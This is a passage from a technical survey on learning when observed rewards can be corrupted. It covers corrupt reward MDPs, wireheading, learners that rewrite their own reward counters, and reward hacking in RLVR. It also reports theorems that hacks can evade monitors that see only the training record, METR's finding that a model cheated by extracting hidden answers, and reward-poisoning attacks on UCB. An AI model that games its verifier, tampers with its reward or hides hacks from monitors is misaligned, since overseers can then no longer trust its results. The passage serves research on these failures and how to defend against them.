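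In simulations with eight possible actions, Block-OFUL collected reward faster than the earlier algorithm for both ρ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.95. The difference grew over time for ρ = 0.95, where effects last longer. In that case, Hwang and colleagues used a memory of only eight rounds, after which the slowest-fading effects still have about two-thirds of their strength. The experiment suggests that a memory much shorter than the theorem prescribes can work. With the prescribed memory of 135 rounds and three features, the learner would have to estimate 1,215 numbers, and the theorem's block length would be 56 rounds, shorter than the block's warm-up. The theorem's settings become usable only in games of more than about eight million rounds.

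The benchmark in this work is the best sequence fixed in advance. A policy that responds to observed rewards could do better, because the rewards contain information about random changes in the state. Hwang and colleagues leave comparison with such a policy for future work.

### When the learner doesn't know its own effect

The results for linear bandits with memory assume that the learner knows how its actions change later rewards and has to learn only θ. This is reasonable for a cache, where the controller has a record of what it has stored and only the demand is uncertain, but much less plausible for the news site. Liu and Jia allow any bounded rule for A, so their model can represent the site's readers. However, the learner would have to know that a sensational headline cuts the next sensational headline's reward to 3/8 of its normal value and the next plain headline's to 1/6, without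 knowing the normal values.

A learner that uses the wrong rule may find little evidence against it. Suppose the music service uses a model in which its choices have no lasting effect. While it plays mostly pop-rock, it earns 0.45 when it occasionally tries rock and 0.25 when it tries pop. A listener without memory whose θ was (0.45, 0.25) would give the same rewards, including 0.49 for pop-rock, so the service keeps playing pop-rock. The only sign of the mistake is that pop-rock earns 0.71 or 0.78 immediately after a trial, and the service would treat these rare high rewards as noise.

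If the learner knows the form of A but not m and γ, it can run several copies of OFUL-memory, each with a different candidate pair of values, and gradually favor the copy that earns the most reward. Clerici and colleagues prove a regret guarantee for this method if the correct pair is among the candidates. However, the guarantee is relative to only a fraction of the best sequence's reward. That fraction is 1 divided by the square root of the ratio of the longest candidate memory to the shortest. If the candidates range from 1 to 100 rounds, the learner is guaranteed only about a tenth of the best reward in the long run. In their simulation, the method did nearly as well as a learner that knew the true memory length, but it had only three lengths to choose from.

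Block-OFUL needs less prior knowledge because it learns the effects of past actions from the rewards. It still assumes that those effects are linear and fade at a rate the designer can bound in advance, since this rate determines the memory cutoff and the size of the bonuses. As ρ approaches 1, the regret bound grows without limit. Neither the cutoff nor the repeated block is a good approximation for permanent effects, such as a reader's cancelled subscription.

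## What if the learner can change the reward signal itself?

If the learner can raise its observed reward without raising its true reward, a regret bound can hold for the observed reward while regret in true reward grows linearly with T. Longer blocks and better planning don't help, because neither gives the learner evidence about the true reward.

### Observed regret and true regret

Suppose that arm A's true and observed rewards are both 0.6, while arm B has a true reward of 0.1 and an observed reward of 1. At the news site, B could be the page layout that collects accidental taps. Write r(k) for the average true reward of arm k and o(k) for its average observed reward. There are then two regrets:

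observed regret = T × max over k of o(k) − E[o(I(1)) + … + o(I(T))],

true regret = T × max over k of r(k) − E[r(I(1)) + … + r(I(T))].

With α = 3, UCB's theorem bounds the observed regret at about 210 after a million rounds. Each play of A adds 0.4 to the observed regret, so UCB plays A at most about 526 times on average and B in the other rounds. Each play of B loses 0.5 in true reward, so the true regret is at least 499,700. A learner that picked an arm at random in every round would have an observed regret of 200,000 but a true regret of 250,000, about half of UCB's.

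A learner might avoid B because its reward looks suspiciously high. This works here, but it fails in another environment with the same observed rewards but different true rewards.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.6 | 1 |
| True reward in the first world | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| True reward in the mirror world | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Any learner behaves the same way in both worlds because it observes the same rewards. If it plays B in N of the T rounds on average, its true regret is 0.5N in the first world and 0.5(T − N) in the mirror world. These add up to T/2, so the larger is at least T/4, or 250,000 after a million rounds.

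Knowing that A's observed reward is accurate helps only slightly, because B's might be accurate too. In that case B's true reward is 1, and the learner's regret is 0.4(T − N), compared with 0.5N in the first world. The learner minimizes the larger of the two regrets by playing B in four rounds out of nine, which gives a regret of 2T/9 in both worlds.

Partial monitoring is the general theory of problems like this, in which the learner's feedback and its reward are separate quantities. As *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) recounts, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer introduced the finite version in 2001 and found that some games are "hopeless", meaning that every learner has linear regret in the worst case. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification of adversarial games by their best possible regret, which is 0, √T, T^(2/3) or T, up to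 logarithmic factors. In a hopeless game, according to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), more than one action could be the best and the learner can't tell from the feedback which one is, as is the case with arms A and B.

Recent work on corrupted bandits also separates the observed reward from the original reward. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), an adversary alters the observed reward after seeing the learner's action, but regret is measured on the original rewards.

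### Corrupt reward MDPs

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extended this distinction to problems with states. Their corrupt reward MDP is an ordinary MDP with one addition. Each state s has a true reward r(s), and a corruption function C turns it into the observed reward:

observed reward in state s = C(s, r(s)).

C leaves the true reward unchanged where the reward signal is accurate, and changes it to 1 where a broken sensor always shows the maximum. The learner observes its current state and the reward signal, but is not given r or C. Its regret is the highest expected total of true reward that any policy could earn, minus the learner's own expected total. A bandit is the special case in which each arm is a state and the learner can reach any state in one step.

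The definition covers errors with very different causes. In 2016, Amodei and Clark trained a learner on a boat racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The boat circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets and losing every race. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, and a learner that hijacks its own reward channel, which they call wireheading.

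An MDP has states, so it can represent tampering that takes several steps. Suppose the news site's observed reward is 0.6 per round with plain headlines. The learner can also use three consecutive rounds to rewrite the click counter. The observed reward is 0 in those rounds, but afterward the counter reports a click for every visitor. A learner that scores each action by its immediate reward would rate rewriting below plain headlines. UCRL2 also takes later rewards into account. Rewriting the counter loses 1.8 in observed reward and then gains 0.4 per round, so it makes up the loss within five rounds of finishing. If the learner can also undo the change, the diameter is finite, and UCRL2's regret bound implies that in a long enough game it will play most rounds with the counter rewritten. Every headline then has the same observed reward, so the reward no longer favors headlines that readers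 like.

Everitt and colleagues tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Goal tiles had a true and observed reward of 0.9, and empty tiles 0.1. With one goal tile, Q-learning's average observed reward over 100 runs of a million steps each was 0.92, but its average true reward was below 0.01. The learner spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, apart from some random exploration. Having four goal tiles instead of one made almost no difference.

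### The no-free-lunch theorem

The mirror-world argument works for corrupt reward MDPs in general. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a learner could face any true reward function and any corruption function, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimization methods.

1. Take any environment and build its mirror by replacing each true reward r(s) with 1 − r(s). The mirror's corruption function first turns 1 − r(s) back into r(s) and then applies the original C, so both environments give the same observed rewards.
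2. The learner behaves the same way in both. If it earns a total true reward of G over T rounds in the original, it earns T − G in the mirror.
3. Let M be the most and m the least that any policy could earn in the original. The worst policy there is the best one in the mirror, where it earns T − m.
4. The learner's regret is M − G in the original and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the mirror. These add up to M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2.
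5. Choose the original environment to make M − m as large as possible. This difference is then the largest regret that any policy can have in any environment.

In the two-arm example, M is 0.6T and m is 0.1T, so the bound is again T/4. If one arm can have a true reward of 1 and the other 0, the bound rises to T/2.

With more arms, the lower bound on worst-case regret is even higher than the one in the theorem. Some arm gets at most T/K plays on average, and whatever the learner observes, that arm could have a true reward of 1 while all the others have 0. The worst-case regret is therefore at least T(1 − 1/K), or 0.9T with ten arms. A learner that ignores all feedback and picks arms at random has the same worst-case regret.

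Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, because without any restriction on C, the observed reward need not be related to the true one. If the house robot avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one.

In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) turns the proof into a game with two buttons. One button gives a point and the other gives nothing, and a scorekeeper reports the result of each press. After four rounds, the reports flip. Either the buttons have swapped rewards or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result, and every later report would be the same in both cases.

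Nik Khah gave histories like this to large language models and asked whether the scorekeeper was lying. With only the reports as evidence, a model with 72 billion parameters answered yes every time the reports had flipped, and 19% of the time when they hadn't. But a flip is no evidence of a lie in this game. If the payouts swap and the scorekeeper also starts lying, the two changes cancel and the reports don't flip. A rule that treats every flip as a lie is therefore right in only two of the four possible cases.

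### Two corrupt states are enough

The no-free-lunch theorem lets every state be corrupt, which may be too pessimistic for real systems. Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions that should make the problem much easier:

- The learner knows that certain states have accurate rewards, and at most q of the other, "risky" states are corrupt.
- It can get from any state to any other, and it can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
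- High rewards are common, so that, for example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

Everitt and colleagues then study two Bayesian learners, which start with a probability for each possible environment and update these probabilities as they observe rewards. One maximizes its expected observed reward. The other treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximizes its expected true reward. They prove that if two or more of n risky states may be corrupt, both learners can have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per round.

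Suppose there are ten risky states with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and every safe state has a reward of 0.1. After visiting every state, the second learner stays in the one with the highest expected true reward, say the one with an observed reward of 1. But in one of the environments it considers possible, that state's true reward is 0.1, the state with an observed reward of 0.1 has a true reward of 1, and the other eight observed rewards are accurate. The learner then gets 0.1 per round when it could get 1. It never finds out, because it would observe the same rewards if no state were corrupt. With 100 risky states, two corrupt states are enough to cause a regret of 0.99 per round.

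Changing the learner's prior doesn't solve the problem. If the learner preferred the state with an observed reward of 0.7, that state's true reward could be 0.1. The proof only requires that the learner have a single favorite state after seeing all the observed rewards, which holds for almost all priors.

This is a worst-case result, so a Bayesian learner shouldn't necessarily expect to do badly. If the learner gives such swaps a total probability of one in a thousand, and this matches how often they occur, they add less than 0.001 per round to its average regret. Its expected performance depends mainly on whether corruption is as rare in the states it chooses as in states generally. Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones the learner prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption occurred at random. A learner that searches for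 the highest observed reward tends to find states where the observed reward is higher than the true reward.

If every observed reward were within a small ε of the true reward, the problem would be solved, because the state with the highest observed reward would have a true reward within 2ε of the best. Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because all their examples violate it. In the shower example, the robot's observed reward is 1, but its true reward may be close to 0.

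They explain that both learners fail because each state provides information only about its own reward. The learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, through whatever sensor or software operates there. If the observed reward is too high, no observation from another state can contradict it. More data would average out random noise, but every play of B in the two-arm example gives the same wrong number, and plays of A give no information about B. To tell a true reward from a corrupt one, the learner needs either a restriction on how rewards can be corrupted or evidence from outside the state, such as decoupled feedback.

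In the model, the corruption function is fixed and the learner always knows its current state. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the learner's actions can change the corruption function or if the information about the state is corrupt. Adding states to the model can represent some changes to the corruption function, such as a rewritten click counter.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

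Similar problems arise in training language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), developers train a model on tasks that a program can check. This program, the verifier, might compare the model's answer with a known solution or run its code against tests. The reward is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it doesn't. In bandit terms, each prompt is a context and each possible response is an arm. If the tests miss a bug, code containing that bug can have an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

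Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study when training makes such accepted errors, or hacks, more common. They assume the verifier never changes and accepts every correct response. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − q).

Moya and colleagues model training as gradient flow, in which the model's parameters move continuously in the direction that increases p fastest. The average reward, p, therefore never falls. The probability of a correct response changes at the rate

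(1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q).

Reward rises while correctness falls whenever the second term is larger than the first. For example, if p rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.45, correctness falls from 0.42 to 0.385. A growing share of hacks does not always lower correctness. If q had risen only to 0.35, correctness would have increased to 0.455.

The share of hacks can grow even when the verifier gives hacks and correct responses the same reward. In the smallest example from Moya and colleagues, one prompt has three possible responses: one correct, one a hack and one that the verifier rejects. The model has a separate adjustable score for each response and chooses a response with probability proportional to exp(score). Gradient flow raises the score of each accepted response at a rate proportional to its current probability, so the more likely one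 gains faster. The hack's share therefore grows toward 100% if it starts out more likely than the correct response, and shrinks toward zero if it starts out less likely.

In a real model, the same parameters affect many responses. Let s(G), s(H) and s(N) be the gradients of the log probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected responses. The share of hacks grows exactly when

(s(H) − s(G)) · (s(G) − s(N)) + q × |s(H) − s(G)|² > 0.

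Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct ones. Suppose correct programs tend to be longer than rejected ones, and hacks are longer still. As the model learns to write longer programs, hacks gain more than correct programs. If hacks are shorter than correct programs, leakage can be negative and hold down the share of hacks. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. For given gradients, it grows with q because hacks contribute more to the training signal when they are more common, so hacking can reinforce itself.

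In a simulated bandit problem, the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of responses. When hacks made up 10% of the accepted responses at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Changing only the features of the rejected responses could also determine whether correctness fell.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had these two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could earn the full reward by copying the hint. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected responses.

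After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Compared with a perfect model, the observed regret was 0.006 per response and the true regret was 0.978. The model was able to learn the task, since it reached 97.2% correctness when training also used audits of its accepted responses. The hints and the fine-tuning made hacking unusually easy, so these results are weak evidence about how often models come to rely on hacking in ordinary training.

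### Why the training record isn't enough

A developer may not be able to catch the problem by studying the training data more carefully. Moya and colleagues consider a complete record of training, with every prompt, response, verifier result, parameter value and gradient, but no information about correctness except the verifier's results. They prove that a developer with only this record isn't guaranteed to be able to detect hacks, identify individual ones, or reduce them without also suppressing correct responses.

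The detection argument compares two training runs that start from the same model, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. If the runs use the same random draws, then at every step they choose the same prompt, generate the same response, get the same verifier result and make the same update, so their records are identical. A monitor that relies on the record therefore raises an alarm equally often in both runs, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

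Even a developer who knows that some accepted responses are hacks can't tell from the record which ones. Any division of the accepted responses into correct ones and hacks fits the record, and so does the same division with the two groups swapped. A monitor's verdict on a particular response is right in one version and wrong in the other, so its probability of error is at least 1/2 in one of them.

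Because of the same swap, no change to training is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct responses. If a change makes hacks less likely in one version, it makes correct responses less likely in the other. This is also true of common safeguards, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty limits how much the probability of hacks can change, but it doesn't determine whether it goes up or down.

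The theorems of Everitt and colleagues and of Moya and colleagues use the same kind of argument, but those of Moya and colleagues allow fewer possibilities. Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem reverses the true reward of every state. Moya and colleagues' swap changes the true reward only of accepted responses, because a verifier without false negatives never rejects a correct response. The learner can therefore safely avoid rejected responses, but it still can't tell which accepted ones are correct.

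The limits on detection and identification are more robust than the growth conditions. They apply to any training procedure that learns about correctness only from the verifier, and false negatives would only add to the uncertainty. The growth conditions require a fixed verifier, fixed prompts and exact gradient flow, whereas real training takes discrete steps based on samples, and developers may add tests along the way. The conditions also assume no false negatives. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, correctness could fall for that reason too. Finally, the conditions describe only the current model, so hacks that are spreading now may decline later.

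However, these limits depend on treating every division of the accepted responses as possible, which is often unrealistic. A programmer who reads code that prints the expected test results without calculating them can tell that it is wrong, even though it passed. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the task can rule out some of the possibilities their proofs rely on. A monitor with such knowledge may work well on a particular task, but without it, no monitor can guarantee success on every task.

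### Evidence from trained systems

In recent tests, trained systems have exploited the programs that score them. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust and believes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often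 a model cheats. OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its documentation, according to the trade publication Research & Development World. Helff and co-authors (2026), cited by Moya and colleagues, found that models trained with RLVR often listed the label of each example when the task was to find a general rule. The verifier accepted these responses because it checked only the labels.

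This evidence shows that observed and true reward can differ in practice, as the theorems assume. The highest of the three time horizons is more than 20 times the lowest, though both count the same attempts, so the result can depend heavily on information that the scores don't contain. METR knew what the tasks required and could examine the model's behavior, which gave it more information than the theorems allow a monitor. Its results therefore don't show that hacking is undetectable, and they can't show how much cheating METR missed. They also don't show that rewards during training caused the cheating, because METR tested a model that OpenAI had already trained.

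## What restores guarantees when the reward signal can be corrupted?

A learner can have a useful bound on true regret if the designer limits how much of the reward signal is wrong, or supplies evidence about true rewards that the learner's behavior doesn't distort. Every remedy needs an assumption that the learner can't check from its own rewards, because of the mirror-world argument. The table compares the main remedies.

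| Remedy | What the designer assumes | What the theorem gives |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption budget | Total corruption is at most C, which is much smaller than T | True regret that grows with C |
| Decoupled feedback | At most q states are corrupt, and each state has a safe observer or more than 2q observers | Sublinear true regret |
| Decoupled approval | Tampering distorts the reports on all actions alike | Updates that favor the right action |
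| Quantilization | Few of the states with high observed rewards are corrupt | A limit on true regret per round |
| Audits | Accurate labels that cover the hacks | Fewer hacks and more correct responses |
| Reward repair | People's preferences reflect the true reward, which is linear in known features | True regret of order √T |

### Limits on total corruption

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced a model between the stochastic and adversarial settings. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution, but an adversary can change the rewards before the learner sees them. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and the corruption budget C limits the total across rounds.

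A limit on C connects observed and true regret. Corruption can change the learner's total reward by at most C and the best arm's total by at most C, so

true regret ≤ observed regret + 2C.

If the adversary chooses its changes before the learner draws an arm, Exp3's bound applies to the observed rewards. With two arms and a million rounds, its regret on the true rewards is therefore at most about 1,665 + 2C.

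But the 1,665, which comes from a √T bound, remains even when no rewards are corrupted. Lykouris and colleagues wanted to keep the logarithmic regret of stochastic algorithms and add only a penalty for corruption. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) gives their bound as order KC times the sum of 1/Δ(i) over the inferior arms, up to logarithmic factors. With two arms, a gap of 0.1 and C = 100, that is about 2,000. Gupta, Koren and Talwar, in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), reduced the penalty to order KC, or 200 in this example, with an algorithm that doesn't need to know C.

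No algorithm can avoid a penalty proportional to C. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. An adversary can report 0 for both arms in the first C rounds, so the learner can't tell them apart and loses about C/2. Corruption does more damage when rewards are rare. For generalized linear bandits, *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) proves a lower bound of 9κC/512 on expected regret, where κ is again large when the reward curve is nearly flat. With a click probability of 1%, κ is about 101 and the bound is about 1.8C. The adversary uses its budget only when there is a click to replace, so it can keep corrupting rewards for many rounds.

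In linear bandits with changing contexts, the penalty also depends on the number of features, d. According to *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), Wei and co-authors proved a bound of order d^4.5 × √T + d⁴C in 2022, and Hanna and co-authors reduced it to d√T + d^(3/2) × C in 2023 for contexts drawn independently. The 2026 paper extends the 2023 bound to contexts that follow a Markov chain. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with ten features, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the 2022 bound far exceeds T, while the 2023 bound is about 41,600.

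### Corruption before or after the learner's choice

Suppose 60% of visitors click headline A and 40% click headline B, and an adversary wants the site to run B. It erases five of every six clicks on A, which lowers A's average observed reward from 0.6 to 0.1. If the adversary has to commit to its changes before the learner picks a headline, it must corrupt A's clicks in every round. That uses about 0.5 units of its corruption budget per round, or 500,000 over a million rounds. An adversary that sees the learner's pick first uses its budget only when the learner picks A. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* calls the first case weak corruption and the second strong corruption.

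Under strong corruption, the adversary needs to erase very few clicks. B now looks better by 0.3, so UCB with α = 3 plays A at most about 931 times on average. The adversary erases at most about 466 clicks, and UCB's true regret is at least 199,800. Exp3 is vulnerable too, because its bound implies at most about 5,550 plays of A and therefore at most 2,775 erased clicks. The inequality between true and observed regret doesn't help, because C no longer counts changes to arms the learner doesn't play.

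Jun, Li and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) that an adversary who knows the average rewards can steer any algorithm with logarithmic regret toward a chosen arm, using total corruption of order ln T. They also designed attacks on UCB and ε-greedy that don't require knowing the averages. The adversary estimates them from the rewards so far and lowers each competing arm's average until it is safely below the target arm's. In simulations with two arms, ε-greedy played the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without the attack. UCB played it in all but two of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 without it.

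*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives an attack on UCB that needs even less corruption, only order √(ln T), and proves that no attack on UCB can improve on this by more than a factor of about ln ln T. The attack lowers an arm's average reward so far that the exploration bonus can't bring the arm back for a very long time. This requires rewards without a lower limit. If rewards must stay in [0,1], the average can't fall below 0, and UCB returns to the arm about ln T times. Zuo also showed that steering ε-greedy takes corruption of order ln T, because its random exploration keeps producing new evidence about the better arm.

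A learner that knows the total corruption C can guard against it by adding C/n(i) to UCB's bonus for arm i, where n(i) is the number of times it has played that arm. This works because corruption of C can shift the average of n(i) rewards by at most C/n(i). In the headline example with C = 466, the learner then plays B at most about 9,000 times, so its regret is at most about 1,800 instead of 199,800.

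If C is unknown, randomization can substitute for knowing it, provided the adversary has to commit first. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of an algorithm that eliminates bad arms, and randomly choose which copy controls each round. A copy that controls one round in 100 is exposed to only about 1% of the corruption, so it learns slowly but reliably, and it can override the faster copies.

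### Environments that are hard to poison

In some environments, an attack requires a lot of corruption even if the learner has no defense. Suppose a music service uses a linear model and offers a rock playlist with features (1, 0), a pop playlist (0, 1) and an even mixture (0.5, 0.5). For any listener, the mixture's reward is the average of the other two, so it can never be strictly the best. An adversary can't convince the service that it is with only a little corruption. If the service played the mixture almost all the time, it would learn the mixture's reward accurately and could infer that rock or pop must be at least as good.

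Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, extended this idea to linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a set of features. The adversary wants the learner to follow a target policy. The paper's test searches for altered reward parameters, of limited size, that meet two conditions:

- The rewards along the target policy stay the same, so the adversary spends nothing while the learner follows it.
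- In every state that the target policy reaches, its action is better than every alternative by at least ε in long-run value.

A convex quadratic program finds the largest possible ε. If this value is positive, the adversary can make any learner with sublinear regret follow the target policy in nearly all episodes, with total corruption that grows more slowly than T. Otherwise, the corruption the adversary needs grows linearly with T, even against a standard algorithm with no special protection.

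Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to deep reinforcement learning tasks by first learning approximate linear features. The tasks the test classified as robust were much harder to poison than the others. The theorem covers only the linear approximation, so it gives no guarantee for the original tasks.

### When the learner causes the corruption

Corruption budgets help little against tampering by the learner. Because of accidental taps, the page layout with a true reward of 0.1 has an observed reward of 1, so each use adds 0.9 to the total corruption C. UCB uses this layout in nearly every round, so C is about 900,000 after a million rounds, and a bound of order KC exceeds the greatest possible regret. If C is instead defined as the sum of the largest change to any arm in each round, it reaches 900,000 even if the learner never uses this layout.

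C therefore has the same weakness as the variation budget V at the news site, because it depends on what the learner does. A designer who assumes that C is small is assuming that the learner rarely tampers.

Tampering also corresponds to an attack that outside adversaries avoid, which is raising the target arm's reward instead of lowering the others. Jun and colleagues point out that an adversary would have to do this in nearly every round, so the total corruption would grow linearly with T. A learner that has rewritten its click counter gets this corruption in every round without further action. Environments that resist poisoning don't prevent this, because they only make a successful attack require corruption proportional to T.

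An intermediate case is an arm that manipulates its own reward, such as a seller who buys fake reviews. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2020), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, assume that each arm tries to maximize its number of plays and has a limited budget for changing its own reward. If the budgets add up to C, the regret of UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling is at most of order C or K ln T, whichever is larger. An arm that is worse by Δ has to add about Δ per play to look as good as the best arm, so its budget lasts for about C/Δ extra plays, each adding Δ to regret.

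An outside adversary can steer these algorithms by erasing a few hundred clicks, but they are fairly robust to arms that promote themselves, because self-promotion uses up an arm's resources on every play. This protection is realistic for sellers, who have to pay for fake reviews, but not for a learner whose reward counter has been rewritten.

### Evidence from other states

With ordinary feedback, a learner cannot check a corrupt state's reward from another state, so Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback. In each round, the learner receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state, which may differ from its current one. Some states may provide no information about certain others.

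When at most q states are corrupt and reports received in all other states are accurate, the learner can find every true reward if it can observe each state's reward from at least one state it knows to be safe, or from more than 2q states. A report from a safe state is always right. With 2q + 1 reports, at most q are wrong, so the correct value has a majority. With only 2q, the q wrong reports could all agree and tie with the q correct ones.

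Suppose two states each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. The learner sees a reported reward of 0 for the first state and 1 for the second.

| Type of feedback | Reports received in the first state | Reports received in the second state | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | First: 0 | Second: 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | First: 0, second: 1 | First: 0, second: 1 | (0, 1) |

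With decoupled feedback, any other true rewards would mean that both states were corrupt. The general condition requires three observers, but two are enough here because they agree. If they disagreed, the learner would know that one was corrupt but not which one.

Under the general condition, Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner can find all the true rewards in finite expected time. It can then use UCRL2 to plan with them, so its true regret is of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. The Bayesian learner that maximizes expected true reward also has sublinear regret under this condition, although it can fail with only two corrupt states under ordinary feedback.

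The exploration phase in the proof is very slow. Its expected length is at most 4D × A^(2D) × S³ rounds, which is about 8 × 10^16 for a grid with 25 tiles, five actions and a diameter of eight. The learner moves at random until it has received every report, so one that planned its route could finish much sooner.

The condition helps compare sources of feedback. Stories about human behavior can describe almost any state, and a learner may hear them in many places, so a state could have more than 2q observers. A person might also evaluate situations while the learner is back in a secure laboratory, which would serve as the safe state. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning instead has the learner infer rewards from a person's actions. Everitt and colleagues consider this less reliable because the learner sees those actions only in its current state. If it misreads them there, it may have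 no evidence from elsewhere to correct the mistake.

The main objection is that someone has to guarantee that the laboratory is safe or that no more than q states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without such an assumption, their no-free-lunch theorem extends to decoupled feedback. Counting observers can also be misleading, because ten pages of a news site may look like ten observers, but if they all read from the same database, one change to it corrupts them all.

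The assumption suits faulty sensors better than faulty judgment. A broken sensor affects the reports a robot receives in one place, whereas a supervisor who misjudges a state gives the same wrong report about it wherever the robot is. Everitt and colleagues note that errors of judgment probably need different assumptions.

### Asking about an action that the learner doesn't take

Decoupling can help even if no state is safe. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) studies a learner that can influence all of its feedback. In each round, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out the first and asks a supervisor to rate the second. The rating, called approval, is meant to include the action's long-term effects, so the learner doesn't have to add up future ratings.

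Suppose the supervisor's true approval is 0.6 for action A and 0.1 for action B, but carrying out B makes every report read 1. An ordinary learner gets 0.6 for A and 1 for B, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, let b be the probability of B under the current policy. The average reports are

- for A: 0.6(1 − b) + b,
- for B: 0.1(1 − b) + b.

A's average is higher by 0.5(1 − b). Tampering raises both reports equally, so it gives the learner no reason to prefer B. But if the learner already tampers 99% of the time, A's advantage is only 0.005, and noise could make learning very slow.

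Uesato and colleagues prove that for a natural class of corruptions, both the individual updates and the final policy favor the right actions. They also tested their method in simulated 3D environments where tampering was possible.

The argument fails if the corruption depends on which action the learner asks about. If carrying out B makes the report 1 for B and 0 for A, B has the higher average once b exceeds 1/3. An agent that persuades its supervisor to approve of tampering would cause this kind of corruption. The supervisor also has to predict the consequences of actions the learner hasn't carried out, which may be hard for unfamiliar actions.

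### Choosing at random among good options

A designer who can't provide better feedback can still stop the learner from always choosing the highest observed reward. Taylor proposed one such method, quantilization, in 2016. In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the learner visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

The guarantee relies on the same assumptions as their result on Bayesian learners, with at most q of the S states corrupt. Because high rewards are common under these assumptions, the list contains at least (1 − δ)S states. The learner avoids the corrupt ones with probability at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)S), and in that case earns at least δ per round. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/S), which limits the average regret per round to

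1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

The bound on average regret under quantilization is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, 0.36 if one in 25 is, and 0.91 if one of two is. Quantilization makes a bad result less likely, but the learner never finds out whether it picked a corrupt state, so it can't correct one and true regret can still grow linearly with T.

Ordinary randomization doesn't have the same effect. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt one. A learner that explores with random actions usually ends up in the corrupt state, while a quantilizing learner with both states on its list picks each state half the time.

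Everitt and colleagues tested quantilization on the grid where Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The table shows average true rewards over 100 runs. Its last row gives the calculated reward for choosing evenly among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles.

| Learner | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
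| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even choice | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

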